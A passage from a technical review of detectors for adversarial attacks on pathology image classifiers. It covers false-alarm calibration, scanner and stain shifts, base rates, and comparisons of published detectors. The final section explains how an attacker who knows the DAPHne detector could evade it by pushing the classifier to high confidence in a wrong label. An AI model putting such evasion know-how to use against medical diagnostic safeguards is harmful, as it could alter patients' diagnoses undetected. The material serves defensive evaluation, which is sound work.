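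The relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of images that score above the threshold. Narrowing the range to between 1.6% and 2.4% takes about 4,800 images. A target of 0.1% would need about 96,000 for the same relative precision. 607 images are too few for that target, since on average fewer than one would score above the threshold.

The count in step 4 also has sampling error. After calibration on 607 cells, a fresh set of 607 would typically produce about 4 to 23 alarms. Babuc lists a false positive rate of 2.0% for four of the five scores in his ablation study. Measured rates would usually differ more from the target by chance, so those figures may be the rate he aimed for rather than one he measured. He also used the validation images to decide when to stop training, so the classifier may do slightly better on them than on new images, which would make the true false positive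 rate slightly higher.

These calculations assume independent images, and patches from one slide are not independent. Adjacent patches look nearly identical, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) points out. According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), the features that foundation models compute also depend on which slide a patch came from, and standardising the slides' appearance does not remove this dependence. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the loss. If each slide contributes m patches and the correlation between two patches from the same slide is ρ, then n patches are worth

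n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, 5,000 patches from 50 slides are worth about 840. The same number from 500 slides is worth about 3,450, so a laboratory gains more from adding slides than from taking more patches per slide.

### Most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the share π of images that someone has attacked:

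share of real alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With DAPHne's 84.7% detection and 2% false positives, a million images would give:

| Attacked images | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 847 | 19,980 | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

For half of the alarms to be real at the higher attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% without lowering the detection rate. An alarm still multiplies the odds of an attack by 42. Without an alarm, the chance of an attack drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,400.

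Nobody knows the real value of π, because no attack on a working pathology system has been documented. A single average may also describe the risk badly, since years could pass without an attack before someone gains control of a scanner or an image archive and alters every image for a week. A laboratory can therefore learn more from a cluster of alarms than from a single alarm.

### Counting alarms on a slide

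A large slide can yield 10,000 patches. At a false positive rate of 2%, a clean slide produces about 200 alarms, so treating every slide with an alarm as suspicious would flag them all. Suppose instead that the laboratory flags a slide when it has more than 250 alarms. If alarms on different patches were independent, the rule would work as follows:

| Slide | Expected alarms | Chance of a flag |
|---|---:|---:|
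| Clean | 200 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 30 patches attacked | 225 | About 4% |
| 100 patches attacked | 283 | About 99% |
| All patches attacked | 8,470 | Practically certain |
| Clean, but a new stain doubles the false positive rate | 400 | Practically certain |

The rule easily catches an attack on the whole slide but usually misses one on 30 patches. Thirty patches could be enough to change a diagnosis if the tumour is small or if the software gives most of the weight to a few suspicious patches. A harmless change of stain, shown in the last row, is a more common problem and adds as many alarms as an attack on about 240 patches.

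The 1-in-4,000 figure is too optimistic, because errors on neighbouring patches are correlated. A fold, a blurred strip or a patch of unusual tissue can set off dozens of alarms. If patches were independent, the number of alarms on a clean slide would have a standard deviation of 14. If the alarms on any two patches of a slide had a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation would be 46, and about one clean slide in seven would exceed 250 alarms. Calibration error adds to the risk. With a threshold set from 607 images, the true false positive rate has roughly a one-in-six chance of being above 2.5%, in which case a typical clean slide would exceed 250 alarms.

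A laboratory should therefore set the slide limit from the alarm counts of real clean slides, which already include these correlations. This is clean calibration applied to slides instead of images, and it is subject to the same sampling error. If the laboratory has 1,200 clean slides, a limit that flags 1% of them depends on 12 slides.

### How scanners and hospitals change the confidence

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues digitised the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners to isolate the scanner's effect. They trained classifiers on slides from a public American archive, using features from 14 networks, and compared the probabilities each classifier gave for the same slide on different scanners. The AUCs were largely similar across scanners, but for most pairs of scanners the probabilities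 were systematically higher on one than on the other. Two scanners of the same model gave almost identical results. They concluded that a fixed threshold may not transfer from one scanner to another.

A confidence alarm uses the same probabilities as the thresholds that separate diagnoses, so it may also need a different threshold at a new hospital. A drop in accuracy can be a sign of this problem. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), a model that recognises how a laboratory preserved the tissue was 89% accurate at its home hospital, but only 56% and 50% accurate on slides from two other hospitals, with scanners from other manufacturers. The AUC also fell, from 0.94 to 0.72, but that is still well above guessing, so part of the loss in accuracy probably came from a threshold in the wrong place.

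Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to imitate large ones at telling dividing cells from lookalikes, using images from two scanners, and tested them on a third. On one unfamiliar scanner, a small network labelled 21% of cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. They corrected the threshold by adding one constant to the network's output, chosen so that the small network agreed with the large one on unlabelled images from the new scanner. With as few as five images, containing about 150 cells, this worked almost as well as choosing the threshold with the correct labels.

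*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* found that, for one foundation model, changing the scanner moved the features of all patches by a similar amount in a similar direction. If the last layer is a weighted sum of those features, each logit then changes by about the same amount on every patch, which would explain why a single constant can have such a large effect.

Such a change affects the two classes in opposite ways. For example, two clean patches, one labelled tumour and one labelled normal, might each have a logit lead of 3.89 and a confidence of 0.98. If the new scanner shifts the logits by 1 towards normal, the tumour patch's confidence falls to 0.947 and the normal patch's rises to 0.993. With the slope at 20, the tumour patch's gradient norm rises from 0.4 to 1.05, and its score in the earlier DAPHne example rises from 0.03 to 0.08. False alarms become more common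 on patches labelled tumour and rarer on those labelled normal, where attacks near the decision boundary also become harder to detect. The two changes can partly cancel in the overall alarm rate, so the laboratory should track the rate separately for each predicted class.

These scanner studies did not measure pixel gradients. The gradient norm must change somewhat with the scanner, since it contains the factor 1 − c, but it is unknown whether the slope changes too. A developer could find out by scanning the same few dozen slides on two machines and comparing the slopes of matching patches.

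Hospitals differ in staining and patients as well as scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites tests of 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres, which found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences. The tests used PathoROB, a benchmark from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in that work, reports that corrections without retraining substantially reduce errors caused by differences between hospitals but do not eliminate them.

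Correcting a classifier's confidence with data from another hospital can make its calibration worse. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant to make the confidence match the accuracy. He fitted the constant at one of five hospitals and applied it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Calibration at the second hospital got worse in 16% of cases. In a harder test, where the diagnostic task changed along with the hospital, it got worse in 61%. Calibration error also varied about twice as much with the hospital that received the classifier as with the one that supplied the training data. Both results are reasons to calibrate where the detector will run. A laboratory that rescales its classifier's logits has to reset the detector's threshold, because the rescaling changes both the confidence and the gradient norm.

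### Can a detector tell a harmless change from an attack?

A single score generally can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in image quality. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) describes a detector for attacked images whose score also responded to ordinary noise, blur and changes in brightness. The score responded clearly to images on which these changes had harmed the classifier's performance, and the paper recommends using it to measure harmful drift. This is useful for quality control, but an alarm from such a detector means only that something has disturbed the classifier.

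Testing a batch of images can give a clearer answer than testing a single image. *USAD* (2026) presents a detector that compares a batch with a clean reference set. On small photographs, the detector was also sensitive to a harmless change, a newer collection of pictures of the same ten kinds of object. The researchers then raised the threshold until only 1% of the harmless new batches caused an alarm. The detector still caught 99.57% of batches attacked with PGD at 4/255 using one of its test statistics, and 99.93% using the other. The attack had evidently changed the images' statistics much more than the new collection had. It is uncertain whether this holds for tissue, where a new scanner may cause a much larger change than a new set of similar photographs. Setting the threshold this way also requires examples of the harmless change, so a laboratory would first have to collect slides from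 the new scanner or stain.

Unfamiliar tissue can also multiply the number of alarms without any attack. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, trained a classifier to separate the two most common types of lung cancer and then gave it slides of other cancers. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar lung slides. The confidence-based detector flagged 15% to 21% of slides from five collections of brain, breast, bowel and pancreatic cancer, three to four times the rate for familiar slides. The classifier still accepted around four-fifths of the unfamiliar slides with normal confidence. GradNorm, the score based on weight gradients and a uniform target, did no better overall.

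Disease may shift a classifier's confidence even in an organ it was trained on. *ADPv2* (2025) trained a model on healthy colon tissue and looked for shifts in its confidence on four types of polyp, as a possible marker of disease. An attack detector would treat the same shift as a sign of a possible attack.

A second detector, for unfamiliar tissue, could help distinguish alarms caused by rare tissue from those caused by attacks. Kahya and colleagues' method compares a slide with written descriptions of the known diagnoses and with one example slide of each. It separated familiar cancers from non-cancerous lung conditions with AUCs above 0.97, and from rare lung cancers with an AUC of 0.87. If both detectors raise an alarm, rare tissue becomes a more likely explanation. An attack is still possible because the method uses features from a foundation model, and a universal pattern like the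 one Wang and colleagues built also changes those features.

A detector could also compare each patch with the rest of its slide. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used other regions of a slide to predict how the scanner had shifted one region's features. Their correction reduced the average distance between scans of the same tissue by only 16.3% to 38.5%. For a detector, comparing patches within a slide would help with a new stain and might expose an attack on a few patches. An attack on every patch would also shift the rest of the slide and could go unnoticed, so the laboratory would still need a limit based on other slides.

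### After an alarm

The immediate response to a flagged slide is to withhold the classifier's answer and have a pathologist diagnose the tissue without seeing it. Finding the cause can wait until the patient's diagnosis is safe. Where the alarms occur suggests what to check first:

| Where alarms have increased | Possible causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Most slides from one scanner or stain batch | New reagent, scanner fault or update, tampering at the scanner | Scan a reference slide, and rescan some patients' slides on another machine |
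| Slides that arrive by one route, such as an upload portal | The sender's scanner or stain, tampering in transit | Ask for the original file or the glass slide |
| One slide, throughout | Rare tissue, poor preparation, an altered file | Verify the file's signature and rescan the slide |
| One region of a slide | Fold, bubble, blur, unusual structure, an attack on some patches | Look at the region and rescan it |

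For the rescan, the laboratory can follow the procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed. It should keep the original file, because overwriting it would destroy the evidence. It should also record what each investigation found, since DAPHne's alarm log has no field for the outcome. Without that record, the laboratory can't learn which alarms were real or which stains and tissues cause false ones.

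European law will require some measures against such attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 of that article of the AI Act requires the technical solutions for high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial examples. The article does not set a detection rate or require a separate detector. Annex I of the Act as adopted in 2024 lists the EU's regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Article 15 starts to apply to high-risk systems under that annex on 2 August 2028, according to the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

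### When to recalibrate

The laboratory should recheck the threshold whenever the scanner, its software, the stain, the tissue type, the image preparation or the classifier changes. Some changes happen without notice, so it should also monitor the alarm rate. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, 1,000 independent clean images will produce about 40 alarms instead of 20, a difference far outside the usual variation of four or five. A sharp fall also deserves attention because it may mean the classifier has become more confident on all images, in which case attacked images may score lower too.

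Gao and colleagues succeeded with five images, but five may be too few to reset a detector. Every cell helps to estimate an average shift, but a 98th percentile depends on the highest scores, and only three of 150 cells would score above it. A laboratory with few new slides could scan the same glass slides on the old and new machines, measure the typical change in score and move the old threshold by that amount. This assumes that the highest scores shift as much as the rest, which the laboratory should check once it has several hundred new images.

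Recalibration requires images known to be clean. If a laboratory instead set the threshold so that 2% of last week's images caused alarms, and an attacker had altered 10% of those images, the new threshold would flag at most a fifth of the altered ones. Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own setting. For one small network, keeping the share of positive cells the same as on the old scanners worked about as well as their method while the true share was similar, but much worse once it changed. A laboratory would make the reverse mistake if it assumed that every rise in alarms came from attacks. Methods that assumed only the share of dividing cells had changed made the same kind of error, estimating it at 4% to 9% on the scanner where it was really 35%. Fresh scans of archived glass slides, made on a scanner that has passed a check with a reference slide, are a safer source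 of clean images than files already in the archive.

### Missed attacks and wasted reviews

Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm from missing an attack, outweighs the work of the review. With a detection rate of 84.7% and a false positive rate of 2%, the laboratory would review about 25 images for each attack it found if 1 image in 1,000 were attacked, and about 237 if 1 in 10,000 were. If a missed attack could leave a cancer untreated, even 237 brief reviews may be justified.

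The average number of reviews per detected attack can be acceptable even when each additional detection requires far more. Suppose that raising the false positive rate from 2% to 3% would raise detection from 84.7% to 88%. Per million images, with 1 in 1,000 attacked, this would catch 33 more attacks and require about 10,000 more reviews, or roughly 300 per additional attack. The laboratory should lower the threshold only as long as the number of reviews per additional attack remains acceptable. Babuc plots DAPHne's detection rate against the full range of false positive rates for a mixture of attacks on his test images. The curve may differ for other tissue and another classifier, so a laboratory should measure it on its own images with simulated attacks.

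The time available for reviews often determines the threshold. A laboratory that scans 100 slides of 10,000 patches a day would get about 20,000 false patch alarms, far too many to inspect. If it reviews whole slides instead and sets the threshold so that 1% of clean slides exceed it, it gets about one false alarm a day, but it will miss most attacks on a few dozen patches. How much that matters depends on how the classifier is used. If a pathologist reads every slide before seeing the classifier's answer, a missed attack is less likely to change the diagnosis. If the classifier decides which slides a pathologist reads, nobody may notice the error, and a lower threshold is worth the extra reviews.

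## Other detectors tested on medical images

Most other detectors don't use the pixel gradient. They compare an image's internal features with those of clean images, measure how the classifier's answer changes when the image or the network changes slightly, or use a separate network to detect adversarial images. Babuc's comparison with DAPHne included three well-known examples: local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Monte Carlo dropout and feature squeezing. Most tests on medical images use X-rays, scans or eye photographs, and a few use tissue images.

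### Distance from clean images

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and an attacked image often ends up some way from the clean ones. To measure this, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used LID, which estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r_1 to r_k are the distances to the k nearest clean images, the estimate is

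LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

LID is 1.7 for an image whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 8.5 for one whose neighbours are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. The second pattern is typical of an attacked image. Clean images vary in a limited number of ways, and an attack moves an image in a direction in which clean images rarely vary, so its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

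The detector compares each image with 100 clean ones at every layer, which gave 26 LID values for a network that classified small photographs. A logistic regression, which must be trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, combines the values into one score. Babuc set his LID threshold from clean images alone. If he also skipped the training on attacked images, his version was probably weaker than the original, and DAPHne's lead over it means less. Network depth may matter too. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) note in *AEGIS* that LID often works less well on deeper networks, and Ma, Li and colleagues had tested it on networks of 5 to 12 layers.

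The first medical results looked excellent. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained detectors on attacks against ResNet-50 classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Besides LID, they tested kernel density, which is high when an image's late features lie close to those of training images from the predicted class. They also gave the late features directly to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The AUCs were:

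| Images | Attack | LID | Kernel density | Random forest on features |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eye | FGSM | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Eye | PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | FGSM | 0.784 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | PGD | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Skin | FGSM | 0.648 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Skin | PGD | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

On everyday photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma, Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to medical classifiers learning simple patterns. A clean image activates only a small part of the network's feature maps, so a slight disturbance elsewhere is easy to detect. Their attacks also shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas.

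The medical attacks may also have been easy to detect partly because they were so strong. At a budget of 1/255, PGD had already reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers to below 0.5%, so many images may have gone far past the decision boundary. Density is much more effective on such images. On small photographs, Ma, Li and colleagues found that its AUC was 0.684 for a version of BIM that stopped when the label changed, and 0.987 for one that continued.

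The explanation also may not apply to tissue. A chest X-ray contains large areas that have nothing to do with the diagnosis, whereas relevant cells can fill a whole patch of tumour. The claim that these detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks perfectly should also be treated with caution. Ma, Niu and colleagues reported AUCs of 1.000 when they trained on one attack and tested on others, but they used the same original images for both.

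Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, needed no attacked images for training. They took the 1,024 final features of a chest X-ray classifier and described the clean images as a single bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ. An image with features y is suspicious if its distance from the centre is large:

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Li and Zhu suggest a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean training images. The method needs one forward pass and no gradient, so it is a natural competitor to DAPHne.

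They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and reported F1 scores, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Their score without any detector is 0.5, which fits a version of F1 that equals ordinary accuracy. On this even mix, accuracy is (d + 1 − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate. If f was 5%, as the threshold implies, the detection rates can be recovered:

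| Attack | Source of the gradient | F1 score | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | The classifier | 0.936 | 92% |
| PGD | The classifier | 0.975 | 100% |
| FGSM | A substitute network | 0.958 | 97% |
| PGD | A substitute network | 0.903 | 86% |

PGD was easier to detect than FGSM when it used the classifier's own gradient, and harder when it used a substitute network's. Li and Zhu explain that PGD's repeated steps tailor the disturbance to the network that supplies the gradient, so much of it has no effect on another network's features. The substitute attacks were allowed larger pixel changes, 0.05 against 0.02, so a larger change did not guarantee easier detection.

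Modelling the data as a single cluster suits chest X-rays, which all show the same anatomy from the same angle. Patches of fat, muscle and tumour would probably form several clusters, and an attacked patch could lie between them without being far from the overall mean. Li and Zhu left this kind of data to future work.

### Repeated predictions

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the switching on after training and runs the same image many times. If the answers disagree, the network is uncertain. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used T = 50 passes and measured the disagreement as

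U(x) = (1/T) Σ_t p_tᵀp_t − p̄ᵀp̄

Here p_t is the vector of class probabilities in pass t, and p̄ is their average. If a two-class network gives a class a probability of 0.9 in half of the passes and 0.3 in the other half, U is 0.18. If the probability is 0.98 in every pass, U is zero.

An image far past the boundary can also receive the same answer every time. When BIM stopped at the boundary on CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases, and feature density was lower in 76.4%. When BIM continued past the boundary, these figures were 4.0% and 98.8%. Density therefore fell most consistently where uncertainty failed, which is a good reason to combine them. DAPHne's two signals don't complement each other in this way because both shrink on confident errors. Feinman and colleagues combined uncertainty and density with a logistic regression trained on attacked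 images, which had an AUC of 0.855 over all their attacks on CIFAR-10.

Ma, Li and colleagues trained a detector on dropout uncertainty using FGSM images and tested it on the version of BIM that continued past the boundary. The AUC was 0.027. When they trained on that BIM attack instead, the AUC was 0.973, which is what reversing the first detector's ranking would give. Detection can therefore depend heavily on whether high or low uncertainty is treated as a sign of attack, which can't be learned from clean images alone. Dropout did well against PGD in Babuc's tests, which is further evidence that many of his attacked images stayed near the boundary.

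*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) examines why mutual information seems to be a good signal. Mutual information measures how much predictions differ between Monte Carlo dropout passes, and stays low if every pass is equally unsure. Smith also found failures of Monte Carlo dropout and proposed using several models instead.

The computation required is a serious obstacle in pathology, because fifty passes on each of a slide's 10,000 patches make 500,000 predictions. A standard ResNet-18 also has no dropout layers, so a laboratory would have to add them and retrain a classifier it may have already validated.

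### Changes to the image

Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the answer changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduced the number of colour levels, replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and averaged similar-looking areas. For each simplified image x_j, they added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and kept the largest total:

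score(x) = max_j Σ_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x_j)|

The score runs from 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold from clean images so that at most 5% exceeded it. Three simplifications therefore require four forward passes, but no attacked images for the threshold. Their best combinations detected these shares of the attacks that had succeeded:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
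| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L∞, next class as target) | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| All attacks tested | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Each attack contributed only about 50 test images, so the detection rates for individual attacks are rough. The overall rate also depends heavily on which attacks were included. Eight of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on ImageNet were targeted variants that the detector caught more than 80% of the time.

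Feature squeezing can miss an attack whose effect survives the simplification or one that leaves the classifier unsure. With two classes, the score is twice the change in one probability and can't exceed 2c(x). The CIFAR-10 threshold was 1.14, so on a two-class problem it could never flag an image with a confidence below 0.57. If simplifying an image lowered the probability of its predicted class from 0.9999 to 0.3, the score would be 1.40 and the image would be flagged. Feature squeezing can therefore catch some confident errors that DAPHne's formula would miss.

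Babuc's version detected 82.5% of FGSM images at 2/255, far more than the original did on small photographs. The small perturbations may have helped, because reducing each colour to 5 bits leaves 32 levels instead of 256. The new levels are eight steps apart, so a change of two steps often disappears.

Random noise can serve the same purpose as these simplifications. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detector that adds noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the prediction. It flags the image if this change is more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images. Like GraN's smoothing, the noise is meant to disrupt the perturbation so that the prediction returns towards the original class.

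One study tested a detector on three networks, using chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the back of the eye (fundus images). The mean detection rate across four attacks was 94.8%, with 3.0% false positives. Results ranged from 89.0% for a vision transformer on fundus images to 99.1% for ResNet50V2 on X-rays.

These attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. All the classifiers had two classes, so many attacked images probably had a confidence not far above 0.5, and a low-confidence alarm might have caught most of them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that their method did better than a distance measure similar to Li and Zhu's, but they didn't compare it with confidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the noise adds anything to confidence, which is available from the first forward pass, or whether the method works when the classifier is confidently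 wrong.

The choice of images and settings also raised the reported detection rate. The 94.8% excludes failed attacks and images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack. For ResNet on X-rays, including them reduced detection to 86.1%, with false positives still at 3.0%. The best noise strength differed between classifiers and was lower for DeepFool than for the other attacks, but a laboratory can't know in advance which attack to tune for.

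*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric for Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Breast Histopathological Images* (Fernandes, Krivic and colleagues, 2022) first estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. It uses the Sobol method, which masks parts of the image in many combinations and measures how the output varies. An attribution-based confidence metric then generally alters the image according to those contributions and checks how often the label stays the same. This takes many predictions but no gradients, so it could work with a commercial classifier that returns only its output.

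The attack was Meta-RS, a black-box method that tries many random changes to find a harmful one. With all eight classifiers, every original image scored at least 0.8 and every attacked image scored less. The strength of this result depends on the number of images, since even zero false alarms on 100 clean images would be compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 3%. If Fernandes and colleagues chose 0.8 after seeing the scores, new images would probably produce some errors. Random searches also often stop once the label changes, which leaves the attacked image near the decision boundary, where any test of stability can detect it most easily.

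### Separate networks

A detector can also work without the classifier by learning what clean images look like. Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022) did this in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, with breast tissue patches and the IBM mitosis model that Korpihalkola and colleagues had attacked. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short random code and reconstructs the image from it. Theirs reduced the 12,288 colour values of a 64 by 64 patch to a code of 500 numbers. Because it was trained only on normal patches, it reconstructed the tissue well but left out the altered pixel.

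The anomaly score measures the difference between the patch x and its reconstruction x̂:

D = (Σ_i |x_i − x̂_i|^7)^(1/7)

The seventh power makes one large error count far more than many small ones. If every value has an ordinary reconstruction error of 0.05, the score is 0.19, and a single error of 0.8 raises it to 0.80. With Euclidean distance, which uses squares, the same error would raise the score by only about 1%.

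The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 attacked patches, or 94.2%. Only 322 of the attacked patches had fooled the classifier, and the detector caught all of them, so its true miss rate for such attacks is probably below 1%. But Alatalo and colleagues give no false positive rate for the test patches, and they chose the threshold using attacked images rather than clean images alone.

This score is poorly suited to PGD. In the same example, shifting every pixel value by 4/255 would raise the score only from 0.19 to about 0.23, even if the autoencoder removed the whole perturbation. Alatalo and colleagues expect the approach to work for other attacks but left the tests to future work. The approach would probably need a different distance.

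Other separate networks learn directly from attacked images, as Wang and colleagues' detection network did. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five such detectors on CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were complete convolutional networks, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from a network. Their accuracy on an equal mix of clean images and BIM images depended strongly on the budget:

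| Detector | Images | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.008 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | Mammograms | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | Mammograms | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Brain MRI | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Random forest | Brain MRI | 70.9% | 97.9% |

On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to twice the error rate. An accuracy of 75.8% therefore means the two rates total about 48%, which is far too high for routine screening.

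Joel and colleagues conclude that large perturbations are easy to detect and small ones hard, but that the small ones also do less harm. Their MRI results weaken the claim about harm. PGD at 0.004, about 1/255, cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.65%, while the DenseNet detector was only 80.5% accurate. The two classifier accuracies add up to close to 100%, as do those for CT (75.4% and 25.6%) and mammography (76.4% and 23.9%), so the attack apparently reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. A perturbation small enough to make detection difficult can therefore still change almost every diagnosis.

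They also combined detection with adversarial training. On a mix of clean and attacked MRI scans, adversarial training alone gave 87.88% classification accuracy, and adding the detector reduced it to 79.99%. Clean scans that the detector wrongly rejected counted as errors, which may explain part of the drop.

### Which results can be compared

The medical studies differ in what they count as well as in how they detect attacks:

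| Study | Images | Use of attacked images | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Breast tissue | Possibly to choose the cut-off | All attacked images below 0.8 | 0% |
| Alatalo and colleagues | Breast tissue | To choose the threshold | 94.2% detected | Not given |
| Ma, Niu and colleagues | Eye, X-ray, skin | To train the detector | AUC above 0.98 for the best methods | Not fixed |
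| Li and Zhu | Chest X-ray | None | F1 of 0.903 to 0.975 | About 5% intended |
| Joel and colleagues | CT, mammography, MRI | To train the detector | Accuracy of 58.8% to 100% | Not separated |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | X-ray, MRI, eye | To choose the noise strength | 94.8% detected | 3.0% |

Comparisons within a study are the most reliable, because the detectors face the same images and attacks. Kernel density beat LID on Ma, Niu and colleagues' images, and Li and Zhu's single cloud beat the two other clean-only methods they tried. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. For example, Li and Zhu's detector and the noise test were both tested on chest X-rays at similar false positive rates, but in one study the attacks continued after the label had changed, and in the other they stopped once it changed.

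An alarm from the noise test would be weaker evidence of an attack than one from DAPHne, even if the images were comparable. It would multiply the odds of an attack by about 32, compared with 42 for DAPHne, although the noise test's 94.8% is higher than DAPHne's 84.7%.

Several of these studies also left out images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack. Working laboratories receive such images too, and they often resemble attacked ones because the classifier's confidence tends to be low on them. Leaving them out of the clean test set can make the false positive rate look too low.

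A fair ranking would test every detector on the same slides, classifier and successful attacks, at the same false positive rate. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) retested eight detectors under the same conditions, but on digits and everyday photographs. A test on tissue images should include at least plain confidence, Li and Zhu's distance, and DAPHne, since they need little computation and no attacked images.

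The attacks in the medical studies targeted the classifier, not the detector. Ma, Li and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on LID, but with digits and small photographs, and the attack failed at least 95.7% of the time. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their noise test, but they did not try one. Wang and colleagues' blurring filter had also looked effective until they tried an adaptive attack on it.

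## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Babuc measured DAPHne's detection rates on images from standard attacks, which don't take the detector into account. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector passes. Most detectors tested this way did far worse than on standard attacks. Babuc leaves this test to future work, so the best evidence about how DAPHne would perform against such an attacker comes from its formula and from experiments on similar detectors.

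### What a fixed test leaves out

A detector with score S and threshold τ fails on an altered image x′ if the classifier gives x′ the wrong label and S(x′) ≤ τ. Standard attacks optimize only for the wrong label. A fixed test runs such an attack once on each original image and counts how often the score also stays at or below τ. A detection rate of 90% means that 10% of the images escaped detection even though the attack did not optimize for a low score.

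An attacker who knows the detector can search for versions of an image that evade it, rather than rely on chance. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value can take up to nine whole-number levels, so a patch of 512 by 512 pixels has up to 9^786,432 permitted versions, of which the fixed test examines one. The detector protects the patch only if every version that the classifier misclassifies scores above the threshold, and a high detection rate on one version per patch is weak evidence of that.

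Fixed tests involve only an attacker who is unaware of the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) consider this attacker so weak that any detector should easily pass such a test. They also consider an attacker with full knowledge, and one who knows the detector's type and how it was trained but not its weights.

### Confidence and gradient norm fall together

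Raising the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer lowers DAPHne's low-confidence term. It also lowers the gradient term, unless the slope rises just as fast, because the gradient norm contains the factor 1 − c, where c is the confidence. An attacker therefore doesn't face a trade-off between the two signals, which could have made evasion hard. PGD already raises this confidence when its budget allows.

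Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often 0.00001 or smaller when a classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when its top two classes are almost tied.

The slope is the only part of DAPHne's score that could hinder the attacker, and it matters less as the classifier's confidence in the wrong class rises. In the earlier example, with α at 0.5, the gradient norm divided by 10 and a threshold of 0.15, an image with a confidence of 0.98 passes if its slope is at most 140, seven times that of the clean image. At a confidence of 0.9999, it passes with any slope up to about 30,000.

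Flagging very high confidence as well would catch the most extreme errors but miss those with ordinary confidence. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels. If misclassified images can lie anywhere from the decision boundary, where the confidence is 0.5, to a point where it is 0.9999, some in between have a confidence of 0.98, the same as the clean image. Their gradient norm is also ordinary unless the slope is unusual.

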